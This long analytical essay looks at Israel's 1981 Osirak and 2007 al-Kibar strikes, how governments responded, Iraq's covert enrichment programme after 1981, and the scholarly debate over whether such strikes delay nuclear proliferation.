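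These descriptions are compatible, because Bush advised against an attack but threatened no penalty for one. Olmert feared that American opponents of a strike would leak the secret, and Bush promised him that his side would stay "buttoned up". This promise mattered more than the advice, because by making it Bush gave up his own plan to take the case to the IAEA, which would have required revealing the reactor. All Israel News reports that Gates was furious when he learned of the promise, because he realised that Israel was going to attack.

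Abrams writes that Bush hung up and said something like "that guy has guts". He told his staff to drop the diplomatic plans and keep silent. Abrams wondered whether Bush had wanted this outcome all along. Bush did like the result, and wrote that the strike restored the confidence in Israel he had lost during the Lebanon war. But if he had wanted Israel to bomb the reactor, he could have said only that the United States would not do it, without urging Olmert to accept diplomacy.

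Olmert's chief of staff told the White House on 1 September that preparations were almost complete. Israel also informed Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, but gave neither government the exact time of the strike. After the raid, Olmert called Bush in Australia and, wary of speaking openly by telephone, told him only that something in the north no longer existed. By Olmert's account, Bush asked whether he expected a reaction and promised that the whole United States would stand behind Israel if Syria responded.

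### Why Assad could afford to do nothing

Israel kept the raid small and quiet so that Assad could deny it. American analysts doubted this would work. Assad had withdrawn his army from Lebanon in 2005, under international pressure after the murder of former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri. Hayden thought Assad was too weak to accept another humiliation and would have to go to war.

Dagan expected Assad not to go to war, because a war would have exposed the reactor, which Assad had hidden even from his ally Russia. Dagan and Hayden both thought that Assad feared humiliation, but Dagan saw that most of it would come from public exposure. Hayden later admitted that Dagan had been right.

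Denial was easier because few Syrians knew about the reactor. Olmert says only five did. According to Ynetnews, the Syrian army's chief of staff had never heard of it and thought Israel had bombed the wrong address. Olmert also says, without explaining how he knows, that Syria's defence minister telephoned Assad that night to ask what had happened, and Assad told him the Israelis were idiots who had hit a deserted factory. If the story is true, Assad did not have to explain even to his own defence minister why he was not retaliating for the loss of a nuclear programme.

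Assad could have retaliated. Olmert says Syria had put 300 long-range missiles on their launchers that summer, after receiving a false report that Israel and the United States were planning a war. Leaked American diplomatic cables describe Syria's missile forces as on high alert after the raid. Olmert's first explanation for Assad's restraint is fear, since Olmert believes Israel would have destroyed Syria's army and government within four days.

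Fear of losing a war would have given Assad good reason to avoid one whether or not Israel kept quiet. But leaders who want to avoid war often still order a limited attack to save face, and deniability better explains why Assad did not.

Israel worked to preserve the silence. Olmert reportedly asked the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attack, and that it would keep quiet if Assad did. Israeli officials briefed Egypt and Jordan and urged their leaders not to comment. Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice wanted to protect the talks with North Korea. She supported Israel's request for silence, and her position prevailed.

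Abrams credits the raid with making Syria more interested in peace talks with Israel, which Turkey hosted in 2008. But Assad had already told Erdoğan in April 2007 that he was willing to talk, so the raid may have made little difference. Makovsky's Israeli sources say the two sides never discussed al-Kibar.

#### Syria's changing story

Syria's first statement did not accuse Israel of deliberately bombing anything, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007). Syria's ambassador to the UN, Bashar Ja'afari, insisted that Israel had bombed nothing and that Syrian fire had forced its pilots to drop their bombs and fuel tanks. On 30 September Vice-President Farouk al-Sharaa said the target was a research centre for arid lands, but the centre promptly denied this. Assad told the BBC that the target was an unused military building, and said Syria might retaliate, though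 not necessarily "bomb for bomb".

Syria also wrote to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, about a "breach of airspace". A UN spokesperson said that Syria had not asked for a meeting of the Security Council. Other members would have wanted to know at such a meeting what Israel had destroyed. Syria would have had to either admit breaking its safeguards agreement or lie, in which case any member could have proposed that inspectors go and look. Bush later wrote that an innocent Assad would have been screaming at the Israelis in the UN.

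### The protests

Turkey protested about its own airspace, not about the reactor. Israeli aircraft had dropped empty fuel tanks in the Turkish border provinces of Hatay and Gaziantep, so Turkey's foreign minister demanded an explanation from Israel's envoy. In late October Olmert told his cabinet that he had apologised to Erdoğan in case the aircraft had crossed the border.

On 11 September, North Korea condemned the raid as "a very dangerous provocation". Few outsiders yet knew that North Korea had any connection with the target, and the blog Arms Control Wonk called the statement odd. No Arab government apart from Syria commented formally, which the Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram* described as the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". Iran, Syria's closest ally, did not comment formally either.

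In October, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said that "to bomb first and then ask questions later" undermined the inspection system and settled nothing. Neither Israel nor the United States had yet given him any evidence.

### Disclosure, referral and admission

By early 2008 the risk of war had faded, and the American government had its own reasons to disclose what it knew. Members of the congressional intelligence committees were angry that nobody had briefed them. The administration was also close to a nuclear agreement with North Korea, and Hayden thought Congress should first know what North Korea had done in Syria. He remembers Israel objecting fiercely, while Makovsky writes that Bush asked Olmert for permission and Olmert relented. On 24 April officials briefed Congress and the press and showed a CIA film about the reactor.

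The IAEA received the evidence at about the same time. ElBaradei criticised the United States for withholding it for so long, and Israel for using force before inspectors could establish the facts. Abrams had argued in 2007 that ElBaradei would seek a deal with Syria instead of confronting it, and that Russia would protect Syria in the Security Council. This was plausible, but it was a better reason not to rely on the IAEA before the raid than not to inform it afterwards. The secrecy helped prevent a war, but it also gave Assad seven months to destroy the evidence, and the IAEA took three more years to reach its conclusion.

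On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council discussed the report in private in July and took no action. By then Assad's forces were shooting protesters, and the Council was already divided over how to respond. It never punished Syria for building the reactor or Israel for bombing it, because the raid had removed the danger that might have made the breach urgent.

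Israel maintained its secrecy longest. On 2 October 2007 its military confirmed that an attack had taken place, after the newspaper *Haaretz* asked the censors to lift their ban, but it continued to conceal the target. For more than ten years, Israeli journalists had to credit foreign sources for what they wrote about the reactor.

On 21 March 2018 Israel acknowledged the raid and released photographs and cockpit video. Olmert was about to publish a memoir that covered it. Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years, and Israel had bombed targets in Syria many times, so an admission was unlikely to provoke him. Israeli ministers presented the raid as a warning to Iran, as Cheney had wanted to do in 2007.

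### What the silence meant

In 1981 Iraq could go to the Security Council with a declared reactor and a favourable report from the IAEA. Israel had claimed responsibility for the raid and announced that it would do the same again, so other governments had a doctrine to reject. The Reagan administration needed Arab help in Lebanon and had to show displeasure. In 2007 the target was secret, Israel did not claim responsibility, and Syria did not ask for a debate. Bush had known about the plan since July and had promised to keep it secret, so it would have been hard for him to claim surprise.

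Some Western commentators took the Arab governments' silence as approval. Egypt and Jordan kept quiet when Israel asked them to, which at least suggests they did not want to help Assad. But in 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes most Arab states, condemned the raid as a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter. Joining such a statement commits a government to little, so the condemnation is weak evidence of real anger, but it still makes it hard to argue that the Arab governments had come to regard the raid as lawful.

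Some governments were silent in the first weeks because they did not know what Israel had hit. Early press reports said that the target was weapons meant for Hezbollah, and the *New York Times* first reported on 14 October that it was a reactor. But Egypt, Jordan and Russia had heard Israel's account privately, and the Council did not debate the strike even after the American disclosure in April 2008.

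Many Arab leaders also disliked Assad. They resented his alliance with Iran, and in 2006 he had called critics of Hezbollah "half-men". But Saddam also had Arab enemies in 1981, and Arab governments still asked for sanctions against Israel. Turkey's narrow complaint looks more like indifference, though Erdoğan was carrying messages between Olmert and Assad, which gave him a reason to be discreet.

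Iran's silence is the most revealing, because Iran was hostile to Israel, friendly to Syria and concerned about attacks on nuclear sites. It probably kept quiet because Assad wanted the subject dropped. Governments that cared less would have had the same reason to stay silent, since they had little to gain by defending a country that denied losing anything of value.

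## What Iraq did after losing the reactor

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention to work on a secret nuclear weapons programme, which Jafar later ran. Jafar had worked at Imperial College London and then for four years at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Reiter writes that he had been detained because the government suspected him of working with the opposition, while the Arms Control Association says he had complained about a colleague's arrest.

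In a memoir that Reiter quotes, Jafar describes meeting Saddam after the raid. Saddam asked why Israel could develop nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said that Iraq needed "something to deter them with". He wanted Iraq to build a bomb in secret, and said this was its goal "from today".

### Staying in the treaty as cover

Iraq could have left the NPT with three months' notice. Jafar advised against leaving because Iraq's enemies would take it as proof of the country's intentions. He reportedly told Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

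Membership also had a practical use. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre near Baghdad, where they could confirm that Osirak was a ruin and that the declared French and Soviet fuel was still there. By 1988 Jafar's staff were enriching uranium in another building at the same centre. According to a book by the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, cited by Reiter, Iraq also asked the KGB how to protect its factories from attack. The Soviets advised Iraq to disperse and disguise them, and to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion so that the structure could be repaired quickly.

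After the raid, Iraq decided to pursue plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time, according to David Albright (1997). *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* reconstructs the programme from captured documents, Iraqi declarations and Albright's own work as an inspector.

Iraq's plutonium work achieved very little. Iraq first tried to buy a replacement for Osirak, but by 1985 it had realised that nobody would sell it one. It then began Project 182, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor with a containment building meant to survive a direct missile hit. Albright estimates that such a reactor could have made 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. But the reactor needed 30 to 40 tonnes of heavy water, and Iraq had barely begun to study how to make any. Work on the reactor stopped in 1988, before construction had started. Iraqi chemists did separate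 about 5 grams of plutonium from material irradiated in the old Soviet reactor, using the Italian laboratory that Israel had not bombed.

### Enrichment with magnets

In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic isotope separation. A separator turns uranium atoms into charged particles, or ions, and fires them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path into a circle. Ions of U-238 are a little over 1 percent heavier than those of U-235, so they follow a slightly wider circle, and the two isotopes land in different collecting pockets. In the largest machines Iraq designed, the circle had a radius of 1.2 metres, which would have put the two beams about 15 millimetres apart after half a turn.

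The United States had used this method in the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had later published much of the technology. Iraq could make the first machines itself, and much of the equipment was not on export-control lists. The machines also had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. But the process was expensive, wasted uranium and needed a large staff.

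Progress was slow, and the first small separator did not separate any uranium until January 1986. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to put up the buildings for a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant was to hold 90 separators and produce about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for roughly one bomb. Iraqi contractors started a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres northwest of the capital, so that one might survive if an enemy found and bombed the other.

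By January 1991 Tarmiya had eight separators, and they worked badly. In their best month, November 1990, they produced 150 grams of uranium enriched to about 4 percent, compared with a design output of 640 grams enriched to 18 percent. The actual output contained about a twentieth of the intended U-235. In total, the electromagnetic programme produced about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium and only 7.3 grams enriched above 20 percent. Khidhir Hamza, the physicist whose memoir is the source for Saddam's supposed order of 1979, said that his colleagues had made those few grams to silence Jafar's critics.

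### Centrifuges and German help

A second team under Mahdi Obeidi spent the early 1980s on gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through a porous barrier and the lighter molecules pass slightly faster. According to Hamza, Obeidi boasted to Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, that he could already separate uranium this way, but could not prove it when Kamal asked him to. Obeidi blamed Jafar for giving him too little support. In August 1987 the team moved to a new site at Rashidiya, on the edge of Baghdad, where it worked directly for Kamal and turned to centrifuges.

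A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. The gas nearer the middle, which is slightly richer in U-235, passes to the next machine. A chain of these machines, called a cascade, can enrich uranium to weapons grade. Iraqi planners had rejected centrifuges in 1981 as too difficult, and Obeidi's team made significant progress only after it found foreign help.

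In August 1988 two German engineers, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, came to Baghdad with secret drawings of centrifuges developed in West Germany. A third, Karl Heinz Schaab, later supplied about 40 carbon-fibre cylinders and helped assemble the first machine. About 20 Iraqis trained at the German company Interatom, where, by their own account, they slipped into classified areas and copied the dimensions of the pipework. By mid-1990 Iraq had a centrifuge turning at up to 60,000 revolutions a minute and had begun to test it with uranium gas. Reiter writes that in August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and plans for a thousand. According to Iraq, the thousand centrifuges were meant to produce 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from 1994.

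### How large the programme was and how close it came

Reiter, citing Hamza and Jafar, writes that the nuclear programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Other evidence supports the staff numbers better than the money. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, although Albright thinks that only a few hundred of them were essential. Albright puts the cost of enrichment at "more than $1 billion". That figure excludes bomb design and the reactor project, but these were much smaller efforts than the enrichment plants and seem unlikely to account for most of the other $9 billion.

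Most of the growth also came long after the raid. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, dates the enrichment office to January 1982 and says the office had no more than several hundred staff. According to the group, Iraq took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only in the late 1980s, as the war with Iran was ending. In April 1987, Kamal's staff began to study what a weapon would require. Iraq later told inspectors that it had formally decided in 1988 to build one and had hoped to finish it by the summer of 1991.

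The plants would have missed that date by years. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb. Albright later projected that both methods together would have produced about 14 kilograms by the end of 1994 and 34 by the end of 1995. At 15 kilograms per bomb, Iraq would have had enough for a first weapon early in 1995 and a second by the end of the year. These projections are generous, since Albright assumed that Tarmiya would overcome its problems and produce 10 kilograms a year from 1995. The head of the centrifuge programme told him privately that Iraq would probably not have had its thousand machines before 1997 or 1998. Albright suspected him of understating the programme's progress, given how much equipment Iraq was receiving before the 1990 embargo.

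Outside estimates fall in the same range. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* projects that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, and Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, suggests the mid-to-late 1990s.

#### The rush to build a bomb from reactor fuel

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamal ordered his staff to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards and build a bomb within six months. Iraq had 39.5 kilograms of this uranium. About 12 kilograms were the French fuel delivered in 1980, which the Israeli strike had not damaged, and the rest was Soviet. Iraq planned to enrich some of the Soviet uranium further in a cascade of about 50 centrifuges that it had not yet built.

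Technicians had cut the aluminium ends off a single fuel element by mid-January 1991, when the American-led coalition began bombing. According to NTI, the IAEA estimated that the scheme could have provided enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of that year. A warhead small enough for Iraq's missiles would have taken longer, because the design was about 120 centimetres across and the missiles could fit at most 80.

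In 1979, the CIA had described this misuse, in which Iraq would seize fuel it had bought openly. Iraq attempted it only when it was facing a war and had much less to lose from breaking the treaty. The attempt also shows how much had survived the raid.

### Braut-Hegghammer's study

The size of the programme in 1990 does not prove that the raid caused it, because Iraq might have built it anyway. Braut-Hegghammer tried to determine this by establishing what existed before June 1981, using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, these included her interviews with Jafar and other scientists.

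She found that the programme was in "drift". Two leading scientists were in detention, the war with Iran was consuming money, and the people in charge had little political direction. In passages quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she writes that Saddam had not secured a budget or the basic organisation for a weapons effort, and calls the pursuit of a bomb "both directionless and disorganized".

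She also argues that Iraq did not intend to make its bomb plutonium at Osirak. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she writes that the reactor was meant to teach Iraqis skills they would need if they later acquired a better one outside safeguards. Iraqi scientists calculated in 1979 how much plutonium Osirak could produce, which is consistent with her argument but equally consistent with a plan to make the plutonium at Osirak.

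She concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but after ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. She gives more weight to the first effect. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her calling the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts the most important consequence. They add that she considers Iraq a special case and a poor guide to what other countries would do.

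She argues that the raid opened a "window of opportunity" for scientists who already wanted a weapons programme. An attack on Iraqi soil gave them an argument that Saddam could hardly reject, and Jafar was available to lead the work. This accounts well for the programme's start and secrecy but less well for its scale, since the big spending began six years later, under Kamal. By then Iraq had fought a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want a deterrent.

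### The argument that the raid bought time

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when the coalition attacked in January 1991. Jeremy Tamsett credits the raid with this in a 2004 article that Reiter considers the best-argued defence. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where it never overcame problems of supply, science and engineering. He adds that enrichment used up resources that could otherwise have gone into secret plutonium reactors, that dispersing the programme made it harder to coordinate, and that the raid alerted suppliers.

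Israeli officials have made larger claims. Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. In his paper for INSS, Amos Yadlin, the former pilot, accepts that destroying a reactor can delay a determined government by only a few years and may even speed up its program. But he thinks the actual delay was much longer than any engineer would have predicted, because later events, including the wars of 1991 and 2003, kept Iraq from finishing its program.

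The former American official Kenneth Pollack, whom Reiter quotes, argues that even a short delay might have been enough to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. If the raid delayed Iraq's first bomb until after the Gulf War, it prevented the bomb altogether, because inspectors then dismantled the programme. A nuclear-armed Iraq might also have been able to keep Kuwait.

This argument is good if Iraq would have had a bomb by January 1991 without the raid. In that case, the sequence of events counts in the raid's favour even though it was lucky. If Iraq would not have had a bomb by then, the war would have stopped the programme with or without the raid.

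#### Reiter's replies

Reiter argues that losing Osirak did little to set back Iraq's weapons programme, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, it was under constant observation, and France would have stopped the fuel as soon as it detected cheating. He also objects to Tamsett's use of a 1983 report in which the CIA said that the programme depended critically on a foreign reactor, because the CIA was writing about plutonium and Iraq had by then turned to enrichment.

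He doubts that Iraq would have built a secret plutonium reactor sooner if Israel had spared Osirak. He sees Project 182 as a response to the raid, and the project's designers planned to reuse pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from Osirak. Even if Iraq had drawn up plans for such a reactor earlier, it was far from having the heavy water.

The claim about suppliers is weak. The raid provided no new evidence of a weapons programme, and in the following years Iraq bought German centrifuge technology, a German flash X-ray machine and a Japanese high-speed camera suitable for testing bomb designs. On coordination, Reiter points out that Saddam's government was already secretive before 1981.

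Finally, Reiter replies that Iraq could not have built a working bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had still not perfected the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that supplies the first neutrons. Iraqi engineers would have faced these problems with either plutonium or enriched uranium. But this is less decisive than he suggests. Iraq told inspectors that it began work on its weapon in 1988 because it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If it had been accumulating plutonium from the mid-1980s, it might well have begun the design work earlier.

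### How far to trust the witnesses

Much of this history comes from a few Iraqi scientists who knew one another, in some cases disliked one another, and told their stories after Iraq had lost a war.

Hamza is the least reliable of them. He has been accused of lying and exaggerating, and Ritter and the Iraqi scientist Imad Khadduri say he had little to do with weapons research. Hamza says that in the early 1970s he wrote the original plan for obtaining plutonium. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) says that Iraqi teams conservatively expected 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year from Osirak, although Iraq had declared an estimate of only 2. In a CNN interview in February 2003, a few weeks before the American invasion, Hamza said that Iraq would have had a nuclear weapon by 1990 without the raid, but also that it had been difficult to cheat with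 the reactor. Both claims can be true only if Iraq had another source of material, and he did not name one.

Reiter adds that, for Hamza's date to be right, a small staff with a small budget would have had to solve design problems faster than the much larger programme did. But Hamza is one of the two sources for Reiter's figures on the programme's growth, which is another reason to treat the $10 billion figure with caution.

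Jafar knew far more and had his own reasons to shape the story. He told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst for enrichment, and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. This account presents the bomb as a response to Israeli aggression, which suited any Iraqi official after 1991, and makes Jafar's release the turning point. He had oversold his work before, telling inspectors that his separators were, or soon would be, better than the American originals. Khadduri goes further and says that Iraq had no weapons programme of any kind before the raid, which Reiter considers an overstatement.

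Jeffrey Lewis (2005), an arms-control scholar, notes that the scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days after the attack. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they were colleagues with a shared interest in that answer. But the official record also supports the timing, since it includes the evaluation of enrichment methods in late 1981 and the creation of the new office in January 1982.

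The records cannot show what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The Arms Control Association cites Iraqi documents captured after 2003 in which he repeatedly told aides, from 1978 onwards, that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Iraq had also done some laboratory work on enrichment in the 1970s and bought large amounts of uranium from 1979, some of it without telling the IAEA. The ambition clearly came before the raid. Iraq lacked an organised programme, but it might have created one later for other reasons.

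### Iraq with and without the raid

| Scenario | Iraq in January 1991 | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Osirak, as happened | No bomb; first bomb's worth of its own uranium due between about 1993 and 1998 | The enrichment plants would eventually have worked |
| No raid, and Osirak stays under control (Reiter) | No bomb and little or no plutonium | Inspectors or French staff notice cheating, and France cuts off the fuel |
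| No raid, and Iraq cheats successfully (Hamza) | One bomb, perhaps by 1990 | Safeguards fail, France keeps supplying fuel, and a small staff finishes the design |
| No raid, but Iraq enriches uranium in secret anyway | No bomb; a programme like the real one, probably less advanced | Saddam organises the effort without the shock of the attack |

Only the third scenario gives Iraq a bomb before the Gulf War, so anyone who thinks the raid prevented one has to defend all three of its assumptions. The safeguards might have failed, because the detailed inspection plan was never finished. France's cooperation is harder to assume, because American documents released in 2021 suggest that the European builders had already contained Iraq's ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Someone in 1981 could still reasonably have expected Iraq to have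 a bomb by 1991, since some estimates cited by FAS put it as much as five to ten years from being able to build one.

A better argument for the raid is that Osirak's used fuel could have given Kamal's staff enough material for several bombs in August 1990, instead of one. Used research-reactor fuel still contains most of its U-235. If Osirak had burned three or four 12-kilogram cores a year, using up 30 percent of the U-235 in each, one year's used fuel would have held between 23 and 31 kilograms of U-235, still highly enriched. The argument depends on France continuing to supply weapons-grade fuel instead of Caramel and leaving the used fuel in Iraq, and neither is certain. More fuel would also not have given Iraq its first bomb much sooner, because when the war began the extraction plant had not processed any uranium and the weapon design was unfinished.

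Betts writes in *The Osirak fallacy* that the raid may have accelerated Iraq's programme and that there is no evidence it caused a delay. The critics' argument that the raid made matters worse also has a weak point, because it assumes that Saddam was content to wait in 1981 and would have stayed content through a war with Iran in which both sides fired missiles at cities. Reiter concedes that effective inspections at Osirak might eventually have pushed Iraq into a secret programme, but thinks the raid probably made this happen sooner. The accounts of Jafar's release and the new office support his view of the timing, though the raid may have brought the secret programme forward by only a few years.

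Lewis reduces the dispute to a choice between two risks, a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a hidden enrichment programme, and says he would have preferred the reactor. The evidence from Iraq supports him. Making a bomb's worth of plutonium at Osirak would have required French fuel and months of conspicuous work in an open pool. Iraq could pursue enrichment without permission, and foreign governments greatly underestimated the programme until after the 1991 war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the raid contributed to this mistake by giving outsiders a false sense of security.

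## When bombing stops a nuclear programme and when it does not

Syria never replaced al-Kibar, whereas Iraq began a secret weapons programme within months of losing Osirak. Nobody has found a second Syrian reactor, or work on one, from the 17 years between the raid and Assad's fall. Until 2024 the evidence that Syria had not rebuilt was mostly satellite images. Since then Syria's new government, which had no reason to protect Assad, has let inspectors in, and the IAEA says all its outstanding questions are resolved. According to Murphy, the agency's board agreed without objection on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach of its safeguards agreement.

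After the raid, Assad still had much of what a new reactor would have needed. The hidden store held 55 tonnes of finished fuel rods, about one full load. Inspectors also visited a site where Syria kept large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). If that graphite was pure enough, it could have served as the reactor's moderator. The damage alone therefore does not explain why Assad did not rebuild.

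### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria had depended on North Korea for the design and the most important expertise. Around the time of the raid, that help became harder to get. The Security Council had banned North Korea from exporting nuclear technology in October 2006, after its first nuclear test, and in October 2007 North Korea promised in talks with its neighbours and the United States not to transfer any. North Korea had broken promises before, but after American officials published the photographs in April 2008, a second Syrian project would have been much harder to hide.

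Syria also had few people who could have built a reactor without foreign help. Its only declared reactor was a tiny research reactor near Damascus, whereas Iraq in 1981 had several hundred nuclear staff and an experienced physicist, Jafar, to lead them. Syrians had made the fuel rods themselves, however, so they could do some demanding work.

Assad had good reason to expect another strike, because Olmert had reportedly sent word through Erdoğan that Israel would not tolerate a new reactor. Photographs taken inside the secret reactor building had also been published, and unless Assad knew how they had been obtained, he could not be confident of hiding another reactor. This plausibly explains his caution, but no Syrian document or witness has confirmed it.

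Inspections explain less of why Syria did not rebuild. Inspectors spent one day at al-Kibar in 2008, and Assad kept them away from the related sites until 2024. Iraq had expanded its programme under more regular inspections. But the IAEA's repeated requests for access kept foreign governments interested in empty desert buildings in Syria, which would have made a new reactor riskier.

The civil war that began in 2011 would have stopped a new reactor in any case. Al-Kibar took about six years to build, so a replacement begun just after the raid would have been ready around the end of 2013. By then Assad had lost control of much of eastern Syria and was fighting to survive. But the war cannot explain why he apparently made no attempt to rebuild in the three and a half years before it. The best explanations are the loss of North Korean help and the fear of another raid, which reinforced each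 other. Syria also needed a bomb less than Iraq did, because it already had chemical weapons to deter Israel.

Pierre Razoux, of the French research institute FMES, told AFP (2026) that the raid halted the programme in 2007. Axios describes the remaining research and storage sites as mostly inactive. Assad may have kept the 73 tonnes of uranium fuel because he hoped to use it one day, or because he could not get rid of it without admitting he had it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussed whether Syria might ship its uranium to Iran during the war, but Syria evidently did not ship this stock.

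Israel continued to use force against what was left. According to Axios, shortly after Assad fell, Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances to the site Israel called "Site 99", to keep people out, and Israel later threatened to bomb it again. In the summer of 2026, Israel saw movement there and suspected that the new government was trying to reach the material, perhaps with Turkish help. The Trump administration asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA. An American official said Israel had never been on the verge of attacking.

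Syria wants to keep the uranium and has shown interest in civilian nuclear power. The Algemeiner opinion article *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* argues that the country has no known plants left to convert uranium, enrich it or make fuel, and that acquiring new ones would probably bring another Israeli attack.

### The argument about Islamic State

Defenders of the 2007 raid often argue that without it, Islamic State would have captured a reactor. The jihadist group seized most of Deir ez-Zor province in 2014 and held the area around al-Kibar until 2017.

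If the al-Kibar reactor had still been standing when Islamic State took the area, the main danger would probably have been radioactive contamination rather than an atomic bomb. The group could not have run the reactor or reprocessed its fuel, and used fuel is so radioactive that anyone handling it without protection would soon die. Used fuel would have been far more dangerous than the roughly 40 kilograms of uranium compounds that Islamic State seized from Mosul University in 2014, which the IAEA judged an insignificant risk. Even a clumsy attempt to scatter the fuel, or a battle around the reactor, could have contaminated the Euphrates.

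The argument also assumes that the war would have gone the same way. Assad would have had seven years to defend the site, remove the fuel or build a weapon. At 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, al-Kibar could have produced about 43 kilograms by mid-2014, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure. But the one load of fuel that inspectors have found would have yielded enough plutonium for only one bomb, so Syria would have needed several more loads to make five.

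A better argument for the raid is that Assad's government, which used chemical weapons on its own population during the civil war, might otherwise have had nuclear weapons too. Even one or two would have made foreign governments more afraid of his defeat, and of what might happen to the weapons afterwards. Israel's ministers could not have predicted this in 2007, so it supports the raid's result more than their judgment.

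### Studies that compare many cases

Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid, wrote that Iraq's and Syria's programmes "were never fully resumed". *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes the remark and objects that it ignores what Iraq did after 1981. Two raids with such different results are a poor basis for a general rule, so some scholars have looked for more cases.

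In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps studied when states attack other states' nuclear facilities. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state carried out or seriously considered such an attack, and used statistical models to test what made either more likely. They argued that a government will act when it feels highly threatened, and that three things increase the threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a very autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign-policy interests.

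Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter attacks. Governments accepted serious consequences when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. This fits Begin's reasoning in 1980 and Olmert's in 2007, although both men tried hard to limit the consequences.

In 2020, other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845, with the same standard error, 1.006. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 4.8. The rerun confirmed the calculations but did not test whether the cases were well chosen.

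Including attacks that governments considered and then dropped was sensible, because a list of actual attacks would have been very short and would have left out the cases where governments held back. But it makes the finding about retaliation harder to interpret. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and the prospect of a war that would devastate Seoul was a strong reason not to. A study that counts this case together with the Osirak raid can show why governments consider an attack, but may miss why they decide against it. Secret deliberations also become known mainly in countries that open their archives, so the list probably includes too few cases from other countries.

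In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether attacks on nuclear facilities delay the development of a bomb. They counted any use of force by a state against facilities related to a weapons programme if the aim was to delay the programme, including attacks during wars. They found that some attacks caused delay while others achieved little.

Wartime attacks on nuclear programmes are useful cases because there have been few attacks in peacetime, but they are hard to interpret. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water plant at Vemork, which supplied Germany's nuclear research, but it was working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in February 1944. These attacks deprived Germany of a material it could not easily get elsewhere, but the project was already far from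 a bomb, and Germany lost the war a year later. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr between 1984 and 1988, and the station did not supply electricity until 2011. But its German builders had already stopped work in 1979, and Iran began secretly buying centrifuge technology while the bombing continued.

In a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times that nuclear facilities in non-nuclear states have been targeted since 1941. Several of these were attacks on Iraq, so they are not independent of one another.

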